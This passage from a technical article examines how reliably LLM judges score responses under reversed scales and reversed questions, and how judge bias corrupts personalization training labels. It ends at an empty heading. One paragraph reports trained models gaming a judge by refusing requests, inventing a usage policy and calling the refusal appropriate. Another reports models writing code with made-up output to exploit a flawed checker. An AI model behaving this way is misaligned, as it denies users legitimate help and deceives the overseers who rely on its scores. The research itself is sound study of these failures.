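Judges can also follow a change in the criterion quite well. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had judges apply a strict safety policy and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. This is an easier test than a reversal, because both policies treat safety as good and differ only in how much risk they allow. A judge could pass by being more generous under the lenient policy, without ever having to give a high score for the opposite property.

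## What happens when the scale or the verdict is reversed

If a judge gives a response 8 for being persuasive and 8 for avoiding persuasion, it may have overlooked the word "avoid", or it may just tend to answer 8. Renumbering the scale can help tell these explanations apart, because the property stays the same and only the correct number changes.

### Habits with numbers

Language models favour some numbers over others. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), 38 of the 43 model versions gave 7 more often than any other number when asked for one from 1 to 10. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) treats such preferences as a source of error in judging. Its method has the judge generate random numbers, uses them to estimate the preference, and corrects the judge's scores for it.

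A pull toward 7 has a predictable effect on the two checks. Suppose each score is a weighted average of the number the response deserves and 7, with weight w on the 7. If the deserved scores add up to 11, the judge's scores add up to

(1 − w) × 11 + w × 14 = 11 + 3w.

With w = 0.5, scores of 8 and 3 become 7.5 and 5, which sum to 12.5 instead of 11. Every sum is 1.5 too high, but without noise the pole correlation is still −1. The habit also halves the differences between responses, so noise weakens the correlation more.

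The next table shows how five invented judges might score a well-written response that deserves 8 for persuasiveness and 3 for avoiding persuasiveness. Each judge also scores persuasiveness on a reversed scale, where 1 means most persuasive. Subtracting that score from 11 converts it to the ordinary scale.

| Judge | Follow | Avoid | Sum | Follow, reversed scale | Mapped back | Gap from first follow score |
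|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Gives numbers 2 too high | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Adds 2 for good writing | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Overlooks "avoid" | 8 | 8 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Overlooks the new numbering | 8 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The judge that gives high numbers and the judge that rewards good writing have identical follow and avoid scores, so no statistic computed from those scores can distinguish them. Reversing the scale can distinguish them, because a habit of giving high numbers then makes the response look less persuasive, while a preference for good writing still makes it look more persuasive. A judge that overlooks the reversed numbering passes the balance check, and this fault does no harm when the scale runs the usual way.

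### Scale reversal step by step

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested seven judges on five benchmarks. MT-Bench, a set of conversations, used a scale from 1 to 10, and the others used 1 to 5. For each judge and benchmark, the procedure was:

1. The judge scores every response on the ordinary scale.
2. It scores them again with the labels reversed, so that 1 means "excellent" and the top number means "very poor". The criterion doesn't change.
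3. Subtracting each reversed score from 6, or from 11 on MT-Bench, maps it back to the ordinary scale.
4. The share of responses with the same score in both directions is the reversal agreement.
5. The judge scores the responses on the ordinary scale a second time. The share with the same score both times is the repeat agreement.
6. The repeat agreement minus the reversal agreement is the deficit, or the agreement lost beyond what an ordinary repeat would lose.

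The repeat matters because judges can change their scores even when the prompt stays the same. All seven judges ran at temperature 0, which should minimize randomness, but gpt-oss-120b, the judge in the APM benchmark, still gave the same score only 78.2% of the time on SummEval, a set of news summaries.

| Judge and benchmark | Repeat agreement | Reversal agreement | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, SummEval | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
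| Gemma-4-31B, SummEval | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4, SummEval | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MT-Bench | 0.699 | 0.575 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-4-31B, MT-Bench | 0.956 | 0.623 | 0.333 |

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have about the same reversal agreement on SummEval. But Gemma-4-31B almost always repeats its scores when nothing changes, so its agreement fell four times as much as gpt-5.4's when the scale was reversed. On MT-Bench, Gemma-4-31B had both the highest reversal agreement of the seven judges and the largest deficit.

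The deficit was positive for 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and exactly zero for the other, gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench. For 30 combinations, it exceeded 0.02, a practical threshold for a difference worth noticing. A larger model wasn't necessarily better, since Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

Inconsistent scoring on an unfamiliar scale explains little of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement between the ordinary and reversed scales. On a subset of SummEval, it repeated 90.2% of its scores on the ordinary scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but the two directions agreed only 65.0% of the time. That agreement is 25.2 percentage points below the ordinary scale's repeat rate and 23.4 points below the average of the two repeat rates.

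### How much the deficits matter

The figures for gpt-oss-120b are compatible with its good results on the balance check. MT-Bench scores use the same 1–10 scale as the APM benchmark but rate overall quality, and a judge can score both poles consistently on an ordinary scale even if it handles a reversed one badly. The model's larger deficit on MT-Bench than on SummEval doesn't necessarily mean a larger bias, because exact matches are harder to get with ten possible scores than with five.

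Exact matching also treats a change from 8 to 9 like a change from 8 to 1, so we can't convert a deficit into points of balance error. This affects comparisons between judges on the same benchmark. Suppose reversing the scale raises every score by one point. A judge that always scores a response 7 now always scores it 8, so its agreement falls from 1 to 0, a deficit of 1. A judge that scores it 7 half the time and 8 half the time now splits evenly between 8 and 9. Its repeat agreement is 0.5 and its reversal agreement is 0.25, a deficit of 0.25 for the same shift. Some of the difference between Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 may therefore arise because Gemma's scores vary less between repeats. Comparing the average shift in points would be fairer.

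The deficit also seems to depend on the property being scored. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest for coherence or relevance. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* suggests that an external reference makes a judge less dependent on the numbers, but deficits for safety were large even though its criteria are fairly explicit. If the explanation is right, principles such as "casual" and "gentle" are at greater risk, since a judge has nothing to check them against.

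A scale's range can also affect scores, even when its direction stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten judges, including gpt-oss-120b, rate sentences for toxicity and sentiment on four ranges of numbers. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, changing the range alone shifted a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points. Most shifts were much smaller, and across all the designs the judges' average ratings were only 0.11 points from people's. The judges overrated toxicity most on the scale from −3 to 3, by 0.31 points on average, probably because 0 suggests "not toxic" rather than "moderately toxic".

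### Averaging the two directions

If a judge favors high numbers, averaging its ordinary score with its mapped-back reversed score should help. With the pull toward 7, a response that deserves a score of q gets

(1 − w)q + 7w on the ordinary scale, and

(1 − w)q + 4w on the reversed scale, after mapping back.

The average is (1 − w)q + 5.5w. It no longer leans high, but the scores are still squeezed toward the middle.

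Averaging usually improved on a single ordinary score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* compared scores with human ratings on SummEval and on BiGGen-Bench, where each task has its own scoring criteria. Averaging raised the rank correlation in 13 of 14 cases. For gpt-oss-120b, the correlation rose from 0.351 to 0.370 on SummEval and from 0.363 to 0.377 on BiGGen-Bench. On the three benchmarks that measure whether the judge prefers the right response, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases.

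Averaging any two scores reduces noise, so a fair test compares the average of one ordinary and one reversed score with the average of two scores from the same direction. The paper made this comparison for four open-weight judges on five benchmarks. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both two ordinary scores and two reversed scores in any of the 20 cases. For gpt-oss-120b on RewardBench, mixing was 2.12 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary scores but 0.07 points less accurate than two reversed ones. The gain over ordinary scores seems to reflect the reversed scale suiting that benchmark better, rather than two biases cancelling out.

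For a principle with two poles, using a second score to ask about the opposite pole is probably better than using it to reverse the scale. Taking half the difference between the follow and avoid scores cancels any bias they share, including a bonus for good writing that would remain after averaging the scores from the two scale directions.

### Habits with "yes" and "no"

A preference for one answer word can have the same effect as a preference for certain numbers. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, makes a judge raise both s+ and s−, so the sums are too high. A tendency to answer "no" lowers both. Like any shared bias, these tendencies weaken the pole correlation only if they vary from response to response, for example because they mainly affect doubtful cases.

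*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether five models agree too readily, as people tend to, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question appeared as a choice between two options and in several yes/no forms, including "Do you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?" Braun concluded that the models leaned toward "no" in English, even when "no" meant agreement. The answers in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

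The balance check gives a different result for the English answers. "Agree" and "disagree" are opposite questions, so if the answer flipped for every item, the two questions would get 3,394 "yes" answers in total, one per item. In the last column, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so the two answers for an item should sum to 1.

| Model | "Yes, I agree" | "Yes, I disagree" | Total yeses | Signed mean |
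|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 | −0.02 |

Four models gave too many yeses, and GPT-4o was close to balanced overall. The conclusions differ because Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model picked the second of the two options. But "No, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, more than the 1,265 times it picked the second option but well below the 2,129 times it picked the first.

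The other evidence for a "no" habit is that models endorsed the first option less often in a yes/no question than when choosing between two options. That could be a real preference for "no", but the two-option question always listed the same option first, so a preference for whichever option came first would produce the same drop.

How often a judge contradicts itself depends heavily on the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, gave 14 judges pairs of questions such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. Averaged across four tasks, GPT-5-mini gave incompatible answers 5.7% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 7.9%, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B 66.3%. Llama models leaned slightly toward "yes" and OpenAI models slightly toward "no", while some Qwen models leaned each way. The lean was under 4 percentage points for most judges, but Qwen2.5-3B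 leaned toward "no" by 18 points.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to flip most of its verdicts when the medical criteria in HealthBench were reversed. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, the same judge gave incompatible answers only 16.7% of the time on average, and 5.7% for toxicity. It can evidently handle a simple reversal, so the complexity of the medical criteria, or flaws in their reversed versions, probably explains much of the difference.

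Reversed questions can also separate a preference for the word "no" from a cautious judgement. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it was wise to use a certain tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored each tool from −3 to +3 by how much it would improve the situation, then estimated the score at which a model was equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". That score should be near 0, but for most models it was higher, which means those models approved of helpful actions too rarely.

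The researchers then asked 16 of the models whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant approval. If caution raises the crossing point by c and a preference for "no" raises it by b, the crossing point is c + b for the original question and c − b for the reversed one. Crossing points of 4 and −3, for example, mean c is 0.5 and b is 3.5. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, b was between 3 and 4 and c was within 1 of zero, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other 12 models were still cautious after the correction.

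### Asking for the worse answer

When a judge compares two responses, we can reverse the verdict by asking which is worse. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, call this Goal-Reversed Prompting and report that it makes judges more accurate. They tested it on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, and counted a verdict as right only if the judge chose correctly in both response orders.

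On 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, asking for the worse response raised accuracy from 61.71% to 66.23% for GPT-4o, from 60.00% to 66.00% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 57.14% to 59.43% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models are from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones.

The gains are also less reliable than they look. Claude gained 21 pairs and Gemini 8. On a second set of 270 pairs, written by Claude, GPT-4o gained only 2 and Claude 5. Claude's original 60.00% came from an earlier study's verdicts, with any ties counted as wrong. The reversed prompt didn't offer a tie, so the comparison may favor it.

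Song and colleagues offer two explanations but don't test either. The task may become simpler when the judge only has to eliminate the inferior response. Thinking in reverse may also lead the judge to approach the problem differently, much as a student might check a calculation by working backwards. The mathematics results give the second explanation mixed support, since Claude and Gemini improved but GPT-4o got slightly worse.

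They attribute part of the gain to more consistent verdicts. Judges tended to give the same verdict in both orders more often when asked for the worse response, and the scoring rule counts inconsistent verdicts as wrong. This doesn't explain why the reversed question would make judges more consistent.

A judge whose verdicts always reversed correctly would be equally accurate on both questions, so a higher score on the reversed question, whatever its cause, isn't a sign that a judge handles reversal well.

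In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this consistency by asking ten models which of two summaries was more coherent and which was less. DeepSeek-chat-v2 chose a different summary for each question 84.9% of the time, but Llama-3-8B did so only 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Favoring whichever summary came first doesn't easily explain Llama-3-8B's low score, because it chose the same summary 76.1% of the time when the order changed.

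Training a judge on ordinary comparisons didn't make it more consistent when the question was reversed. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on comparisons of search results. Its agreement with reference rankings from GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 57.2% to 75.0%, but its consistency between "more relevant" and "less relevant" fell from 64.7% to 63.1%. Adding reversed comparisons to the training data raised consistency to 85.5% and left agreement almost unchanged, at 74.9%.

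## How a failing judge corrupts training labels

In the APM benchmark, the most successful personalization method turns the judge's scores into a training label for each user, so the judge's errors can end up in the labels.

### From scores to a label

In the method Spohn and colleagues call routing, a small classifier reads a user's past prompts and predicts one principle and one direction, such as "avoid persuasive". The assistant then receives a matching style instruction.

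To train the classifier, they need a label for each of 4,000 simulated users. For every principle, a language model writes a following response, under an instruction to follow the principle, and an avoiding response, under an instruction to avoid it. Ten principles give 20 responses and 20 possible labels. Spohn and colleagues tried four ways of turning the scores into a training target:

- **Margin** subtracts the avoiding response's score from the following response's score for each principle. The largest difference, ignoring its sign, picks the principle, and the sign gives the direction.
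- **Two-sided argmax** picks the response with the highest of the 20 scores. The instruction behind that response becomes the label.
- **One-sided argmax** uses only the ten following responses and picks the score farthest from the midpoint of 5.5. A score above the midpoint means the user likes the principle, and a score below it means the user dislikes it.
- **Regression** trains the model to predict all 20 scores instead of a single label.

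The printed formula for the margin is

m_j = J_j(y_j+) − J_j(y_j−),

where J_j is the judge's score for principle j, and y_j+ and y_j− are the following and avoiding responses. The formula omits the user. Taken literally, it would give nearly everyone the same label, because a response written to be persuasive is usually more persuasive than one written not to be, whoever reads it. But the paper also lets each method ask a simulated user to score any response during training. The formula works if the judge gives these scores on a particular user's behalf, so that someone who dislikes persuasion gives a high score to a response that avoids it.

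### One user and five judges

Suppose a user dislikes persuasive writing and doesn't care how casual or elaborate a response is. The table shows how five invented judges might score the responses for this user. In each pair of scores, the first is for the response that follows the principle.

| Judge | Persuasive | Casual | Elaborate | Margin label | Two-sided label | One-sided label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
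| Accurate | 2, 9 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | Avoid persuasive | Avoid persuasive | Avoid persuasive |
| Adds 3 to every score, up to 10 | 5, 10 | 9, 9 | 8, 8 | Avoid persuasive | Avoid persuasive | Follow casual |
| Adds 4 to the casual pair | 2, 9 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | Avoid persuasive | Casual, direction tied | Follow casual |
| Adds 4 to every following response | 6, 9 | 10, 6 | 9, 5 | Follow casual or elaborate (tied) | Follow casual | Follow casual |
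| Direction-blind | 9, 2 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | Follow persuasive | Follow persuasive | Follow persuasive |

Adding 3 to every score is enough to break one-sided argmax. The persuasive response rises from 2 to 5, which looks like indifference, while the casual response rises from 6 to 9, which looks like a strong preference. Two-sided argmax only just works. The margin for "persuasive" shrinks from −7 to −5 because scores can't exceed 10, but it is still the largest in magnitude. If the judge added one more point, the casual pair would also score 10.

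Adding 4 to the casual pair alone also breaks two-sided argmax, because the highest score now belongs to a principle the user doesn't care about. The margin still works because subtracting one casual response's score from the other's cancels the extra points.

The margin can't remove a bias that favors one response in a pair. For example, responses written to avoid a principle may come out flat, and the judge may give 4 extra points to the livelier responses written to follow it. The margins are then −3 for "persuasive" and +4 for both "casual" and "elaborate", and all three labels are wrong.

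The direction-blind judge should score how well each response avoids persuasion, but it scores persuasiveness instead. Every method that uses these scores picks the right principle and the wrong direction. The same would happen for about half of the users in the benchmark, those who dislike a principle. Users who want persuasion and users who want to avoid it would all get the label "follow persuasive", so the classifier would learn to give both groups persuasive responses.

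Regression copies these errors into its predictions. If the system then follows the instruction with the highest predicted score, it makes the same mistakes as two-sided argmax in this example. But keeping all the scores lets a developer correct some errors. If the judge adds 4 to the casual pair for every user, the developer can remove the bias by subtracting each response type's average score across users. Subtracting averages doesn't help with a direction-blind judge, which gives the same scores to users with opposite tastes.

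Spohn and colleagues are concerned about noise from judges that score both poles high, which suggests that the system uses avoid scores in the training labels. If it instead asked only for the follow score and used 11 minus that score for users who dislike the principle, a direction-blind judge would do no harm.

### What the comparison of labels measures

Spohn and colleagues tested all four labelling methods with Qwen-3.5-27B as the assistant. They measured the gain, which is how much higher a personalized response scores than a non-personalized one for the same user.

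| Labelling method | Average score gain |
|---|---|
| Margin | +1.11 |
| Two-sided argmax | +1.17 |
| One-sided argmax | +0.49 |
| Regression | +1.33 |

With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the order was similar: +0.76 for regression, +0.65 for margin and +0.25 for one-sided argmax.

The gap between margin and two-sided argmax is too small to mean much, since the margin method's gain had a standard deviation of 0.27 across the ten random mappings. Spohn and colleagues conclude that comparing scores within each principle isn't strictly necessary with a suitable judge. The invented example is consistent with this, because the two methods gave different labels only when the judge favored one principle's responses or one response in each pair.

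One-sided argmax did much worse, which Spohn and colleagues take as evidence that the classifier needs both responses. The method also assumes that scores are symmetric around 5.5. An accurate judge can violate this assumption, for example if it rarely gives scores above 6 for doubt, even to responses written to express doubt. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations for the worse result.

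All four methods used scores from gpt-oss-120b, which did well on both checks. The experiment varies the labelling but not the judge, so it doesn't measure the harm done by a judge that fails the checks. A direct test would build the labels with a failing judge and evaluate the trained system with a better one.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the labels. An "oracle" version of routing, which is given each user's true preference, gained +1.93. Much of the gap between this and the margin method seems to come from giving the classifier too little evidence, since the margin method's gain rose from +0.76 with one past prompt per user to +1.50 with four, and from +0.38 with 500 training users to +1.11 with 4,000. Spohn and colleagues conclude instead that the labels are the bottleneck. The benchmark includes every user's true preference, so comparing the labels with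 these would show how many are wrong.

### Why a biased judge can't lift the baseline

Spohn and colleagues' proof that an assistant that ignores its user has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge, starts from the reward for a response y:

r = Σ p_j J_j(y), with p = Ca,

where a describes the user's traits and the random matrix C turns them into preferences. Expanding p gives a sum of terms of the form

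C_ji × a_i × J_j(y).

The proof then takes three steps:

1. The benchmark draws C without looking at the users, the prompts or the responses. An assistant that ignores the user's history has no way to learn anything about C.
2. C_ji is therefore independent of the rest of the term, so the expected value of the term is E[C_ji] × E[a_i J_j(y)].
3. The entries of C average zero, so every term is zero, whatever the judge's scores are.

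If a judge gives every response 10 for persuasiveness, the reward is +10 when the user likes persuasion and −10 when the user dislikes it. The two cases are equally likely, so the average reward is zero.

A second theorem shows that when two unpersonalized responses are compared, each wins half the time, with ties counting as half a win. This requires the user's preferences to be as likely as their exact opposites, which is stricter than requiring them to average zero. For example, a preference that is +2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise averages zero, but the response that scores higher on the principle wins only a third of the comparisons.

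The theorems hold on average over many mappings, but the experiments use ten. The baseline was still close to zero. Comparing non-personalized responses from Qwen-3.5-27B with one another gave an average difference of +0.02.

This result doesn't protect the training labels. Each label belongs to one user under one mapping, and the classifier trains on that mapping alone. If a direction-blind judge reverses a user's label, an opposite error under another mapping can't correct it.

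The result also doesn't guarantee that the benchmark can detect real adaptation. Suppose an unpersonalized response scores 5 for persuasiveness. A perfectly adapted assistant writes a response that scores 8 for users who like persuasion and one that scores 3 for users who dislike it. Its reward is 3 points higher for the first group and 2 points higher for the second, so the average gain is 2.5. The table shows what other judges would report for the same responses.

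| Judge | Scores for the three responses | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8, 5, 3 | +2.5 |
| Pulled halfway toward 7 | 7.5, 6, 5 | +1.25 |
| Always answers 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Scores the principle backwards | 3, 6, 8 | −2.5 |

All four judges give the unpersonalized assistant an expected reward of zero. But the judge that always answers 8 makes perfect personalization look useless, and the backwards judge makes it look harmful.

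The theorem also stops applying once an assistant uses labels, because its responses then depend on C. If the judge wrongly scores longer responses as more persuasive, the labels can train the assistant to write them for users who like persuasion, and the same judge will then reward them.

Finally, the proof depends on counting the follow score negatively for users who dislike a principle. If their reward were the avoid score instead, an unpersonalized response would earn (s+ + s−)/2 on average, which is the same for every response only if the judge is balanced. Of two unpersonalized responses, a well-written one that scores 10 and 5 would earn 7.5, while a badly written one that scores 6 and 1 would earn 3.5.

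### Random and systematic errors

The same share of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage. In APM's default setting, ten attributes with two directions each give 20 kinds of user. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, about 75% of the labels for each kind are still right, so a classifier that learns the most common label for each kind gets all 20 right.

Now suppose the judge is direction-blind on five of the ten principles. A quarter of the labels are again wrong, but the errors now include every label for five kinds of user. The classifier learns the wrong direction for all five, and adding more training users with the same faulty labels won't help.

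*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors by what causes them. A random error is equally likely for any response with the same correct verdict. A systematic error depends on a property of the question or response, such as its format or a keyword, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Models can tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect automatic checks. If errors are random, the learning signal is roughly proportional to

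J = 1 − (share of bad responses accepted) − (share of good responses rejected).

In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. A 40% error rate in both directions gives J = 0.2, so the model should learn more slowly but still improve. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

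For users who dislike a principle, a completely direction-blind judge accepts every response they dislike and rejects every response they like. J is then −1, and training pushes the model in the wrong direction at full strength.

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by training two small models on decimal arithmetic. In some runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The models that learned to say "Certainly" still mostly did the arithmetic properly, while those that learned to say "python" wrote code with made-up output.

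Wrongly rejecting answers was less harmful, because the models could learn to avoid the rejection. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy still improved.

The initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When it accepted them only on one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the model toward answers that are too high or too low.

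The models in these experiments generate new responses as they train, so they can find more of the checker's mistakes. A routing classifier learns from fixed labels, so it can reproduce a judge's errors in those labels but can't find others.

Assistants trained directly on judge scores do have that opportunity. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used their scores to train other models. Models trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring got higher and higher scores from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Judges that did reason agreed only slightly better with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, yet the models trained with them got high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

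Part of that success came from deception. The models learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This tactic also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

### When the error depends on the example

The location of errors also matters when training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in a public dataset of human preferences, then used the altered data to train reward models, which learn to score responses. The labels came from people, but a judge that picks the wrong response produces the same kind of error.

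Swapping 30% of the labels did far more damage when Wu chose the pairs with the smallest score gaps than when he chose those with the largest. For the smaller of the two models, swapping the close pairs reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. This is a problem for AI labels because judges are likely to make more mistakes on close pairs.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such damage. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but reversed 11% of its preferences. With 50% of the labels swapped, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, even though its scores for the chosen responses still rose as the number of options increased.

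Other work also finds that the chance of an error varies from example to example. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement over preferences. *CleanRM* (2026) shows mathematically that when a label is very likely to be wrong, standard training pushes a reward model to memorize the wrong label instead of learning the underlying preference.

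Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference. Random labels did more harm, with accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, falling from 0.804 with 25% random labels to 0.722 with 75%. A systematic shift can be harmless to the margin label because adding the same amount to both responses' scores leaves their difference unchanged.

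Even labels with a random direction can leave a model worse at some tasks than before training. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When they picked the pairs at random instead of using a judge, Qwen3-8B's score on a legal benchmark fell from 41.29 to 33.39, but its score for following instructions rose from 25.67 to 29.67.

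Wang and colleagues suggest that random pairs often reverse the legally correct preference, but reversed labels alone don't explain a fall of eight points, because a randomly chosen preference should be right about as often as it is wrong. Training on contradictory pairs may also harm the model. The result comes from a single training run.

### Where biased labels come from

The examples in a judge's prompt can cause a one-sided bias. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge became too lenient when most of its examples showed accepted answers. On one dataset, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Examples that mostly showed rejected answers didn't make it correspondingly strict. If a judge is equally lenient when scoring a principle and its opposite, the follow and avoid scores will both be too high.

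Faulty labels can also remain in widely used data for months. UltraFeedback is a large dataset of AI-scored responses that developers use for preference training. Wu describes a scoring bug in it that went unnoticed until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. *BiasScope* (2026) found that training on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback could still raise a model's error rate on RewardBench, whereas adding examples designed to expose the judge's biases lowered it.

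### Subtracting the avoid score

A developer can also build labels from the half-difference, (s+ − s−)/2, which cancels any bias that affects both poles equally. Meyer and colleagues use it to estimate a model's personality traits from forward and reversed questions. The half-difference changes sign for a user who dislikes the principle.

The margin cancels a bias only if the bias affects both responses in a pair equally, but the half-difference cancels it within each response and so still works when the judge favors one of them. The next table again uses the judge that adds 4 points to every following response. The judge now also scores how well each response suits a user with the opposite taste, with the same bonus and the same maximum of 10.

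| Pair | Scores for this user | Scores for the opposite user | Half-differences | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 6, 9 | 10, 2 | −2, 3.5 | −5.5 |
| Casual | 10, 6 | 9, 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Elaborate | 9, 5 | 10, 6 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 |

The label is "avoid persuasive" again. The margin would be −7, as it was for the accurate judge, if the limit of 10 hadn't removed part of the bonus from one score.

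A direction-blind judge gives both questions the same score, so every half-difference is 0. The judge then produces no label instead of a wrong one, which is much easier to notice. In practice, noise will create small differences that still yield a label, so the developer should discard labels whose margins are no larger than the noise.

Scoring the opposite principle requires a second judge call for each response. With 4,000 users, 20 responses per user and one score per response, that adds 80,000 calls. Wang and colleagues estimate that 5.38 million judge calls cost them $1,600 to $1,900. At that rate, the extra calls would cost roughly $25. A judge that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

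Related methods already use subtraction to build labels or correct scores. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) measures how much more likely a model is to write a response under a positive prompt, such as one asking for harmlessness, than under a negative one. The response with the larger difference is labeled as preferred. Anything that raises a response's likelihood equally under both prompts cancels out.

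Fujinuma's method compares two models instead of two questions. It takes the log probability that the main judge assigns to each score and subtracts a weighted log probability from an assistant model. If both models favor a 4 regardless of the text, the subtraction weakens that preference.

Wang and colleagues use a second score as a filter. They score each response with two judge prompts, one for how well it meets a criterion and another, which doesn't mention the criterion, for its overall quality. They keep a pair only if the preferred response scores higher on both. With the full method, Qwen3-8B scored 47.89 on the legal benchmark, compared with 44.10 using only the criterion score and 42.49 using only the quality score. The full method also filters the data in other ways, so the second score may not account for the whole improvement.

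A similar filter could keep a pair only if the response meant to follow the principle has both the higher follow score and the lower avoid score. It would reject every pair from a direction-blind judge, but also some pairs that subtraction ranks correctly. Suppose a large bonus gives the persuasive response 10 on both questions, while the other response gets 2 for following the principle and 9 for avoiding it. The filter rejects this pair because the persuasive response has the higher avoid score. The half-differences, 0 and −3.5, still rank the two responses correctly.

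Subtraction removes a judge's bias completely only if the bias is the same size for both questions. If a judge adds 4 to a follow score and 2 to the matching avoid score, the half-difference is still 1 point too high. Subtraction also can't correct an error that changes sign with the question, such as mistaking length for persuasiveness.

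## Running the checks, and what a pass does not show

A developer can run both checks before building any training labels. Even if the judge passes both, the developer needs other tests to establish that it is scoring the right property.

### The procedure

1. Collect responses that vary on every principle. For ten principles, 40 prompts with five responses each would do. One of the five is an ordinary response, and the other four are two pairs, each written to follow and to avoid one principle. If the principles rotate from prompt to prompt, each gets eight such pairs among the 200 responses.
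2. Write the two questions for each principle, state what 1 and 10 mean, and check that the poles are true opposites.
3. Score each response in separate calls, with one principle and one pole per call. Use the settings planned for the real scoring, including any reasoning before the answer.
4. Score at least 50 of the responses a second time under both questions, to measure noise.
5. Compute the balance error, signed mean and pole correlation for each principle, with intervals.
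6. For each principle, read the ten or so responses whose scores miss 11 by the most.

Reading the responses is worthwhile because errors often cluster. In the test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on science answers, Zhu found that five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. It also helps to read a few responses whose two scores are extreme and sum to exactly 11, because a judge that scores the wrong property makes its mistakes on those responses.

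Replies without a valid score belong in the results too. Zhu left out 30 of 210 responses because the judge's output didn't contain ten clear verdicts, which left two questions with no responses at all. The judge's error rate was 4.72% on the remaining 180 responses, but would be 18.3% if every missing verdict counted as an error.

### Cost and precision

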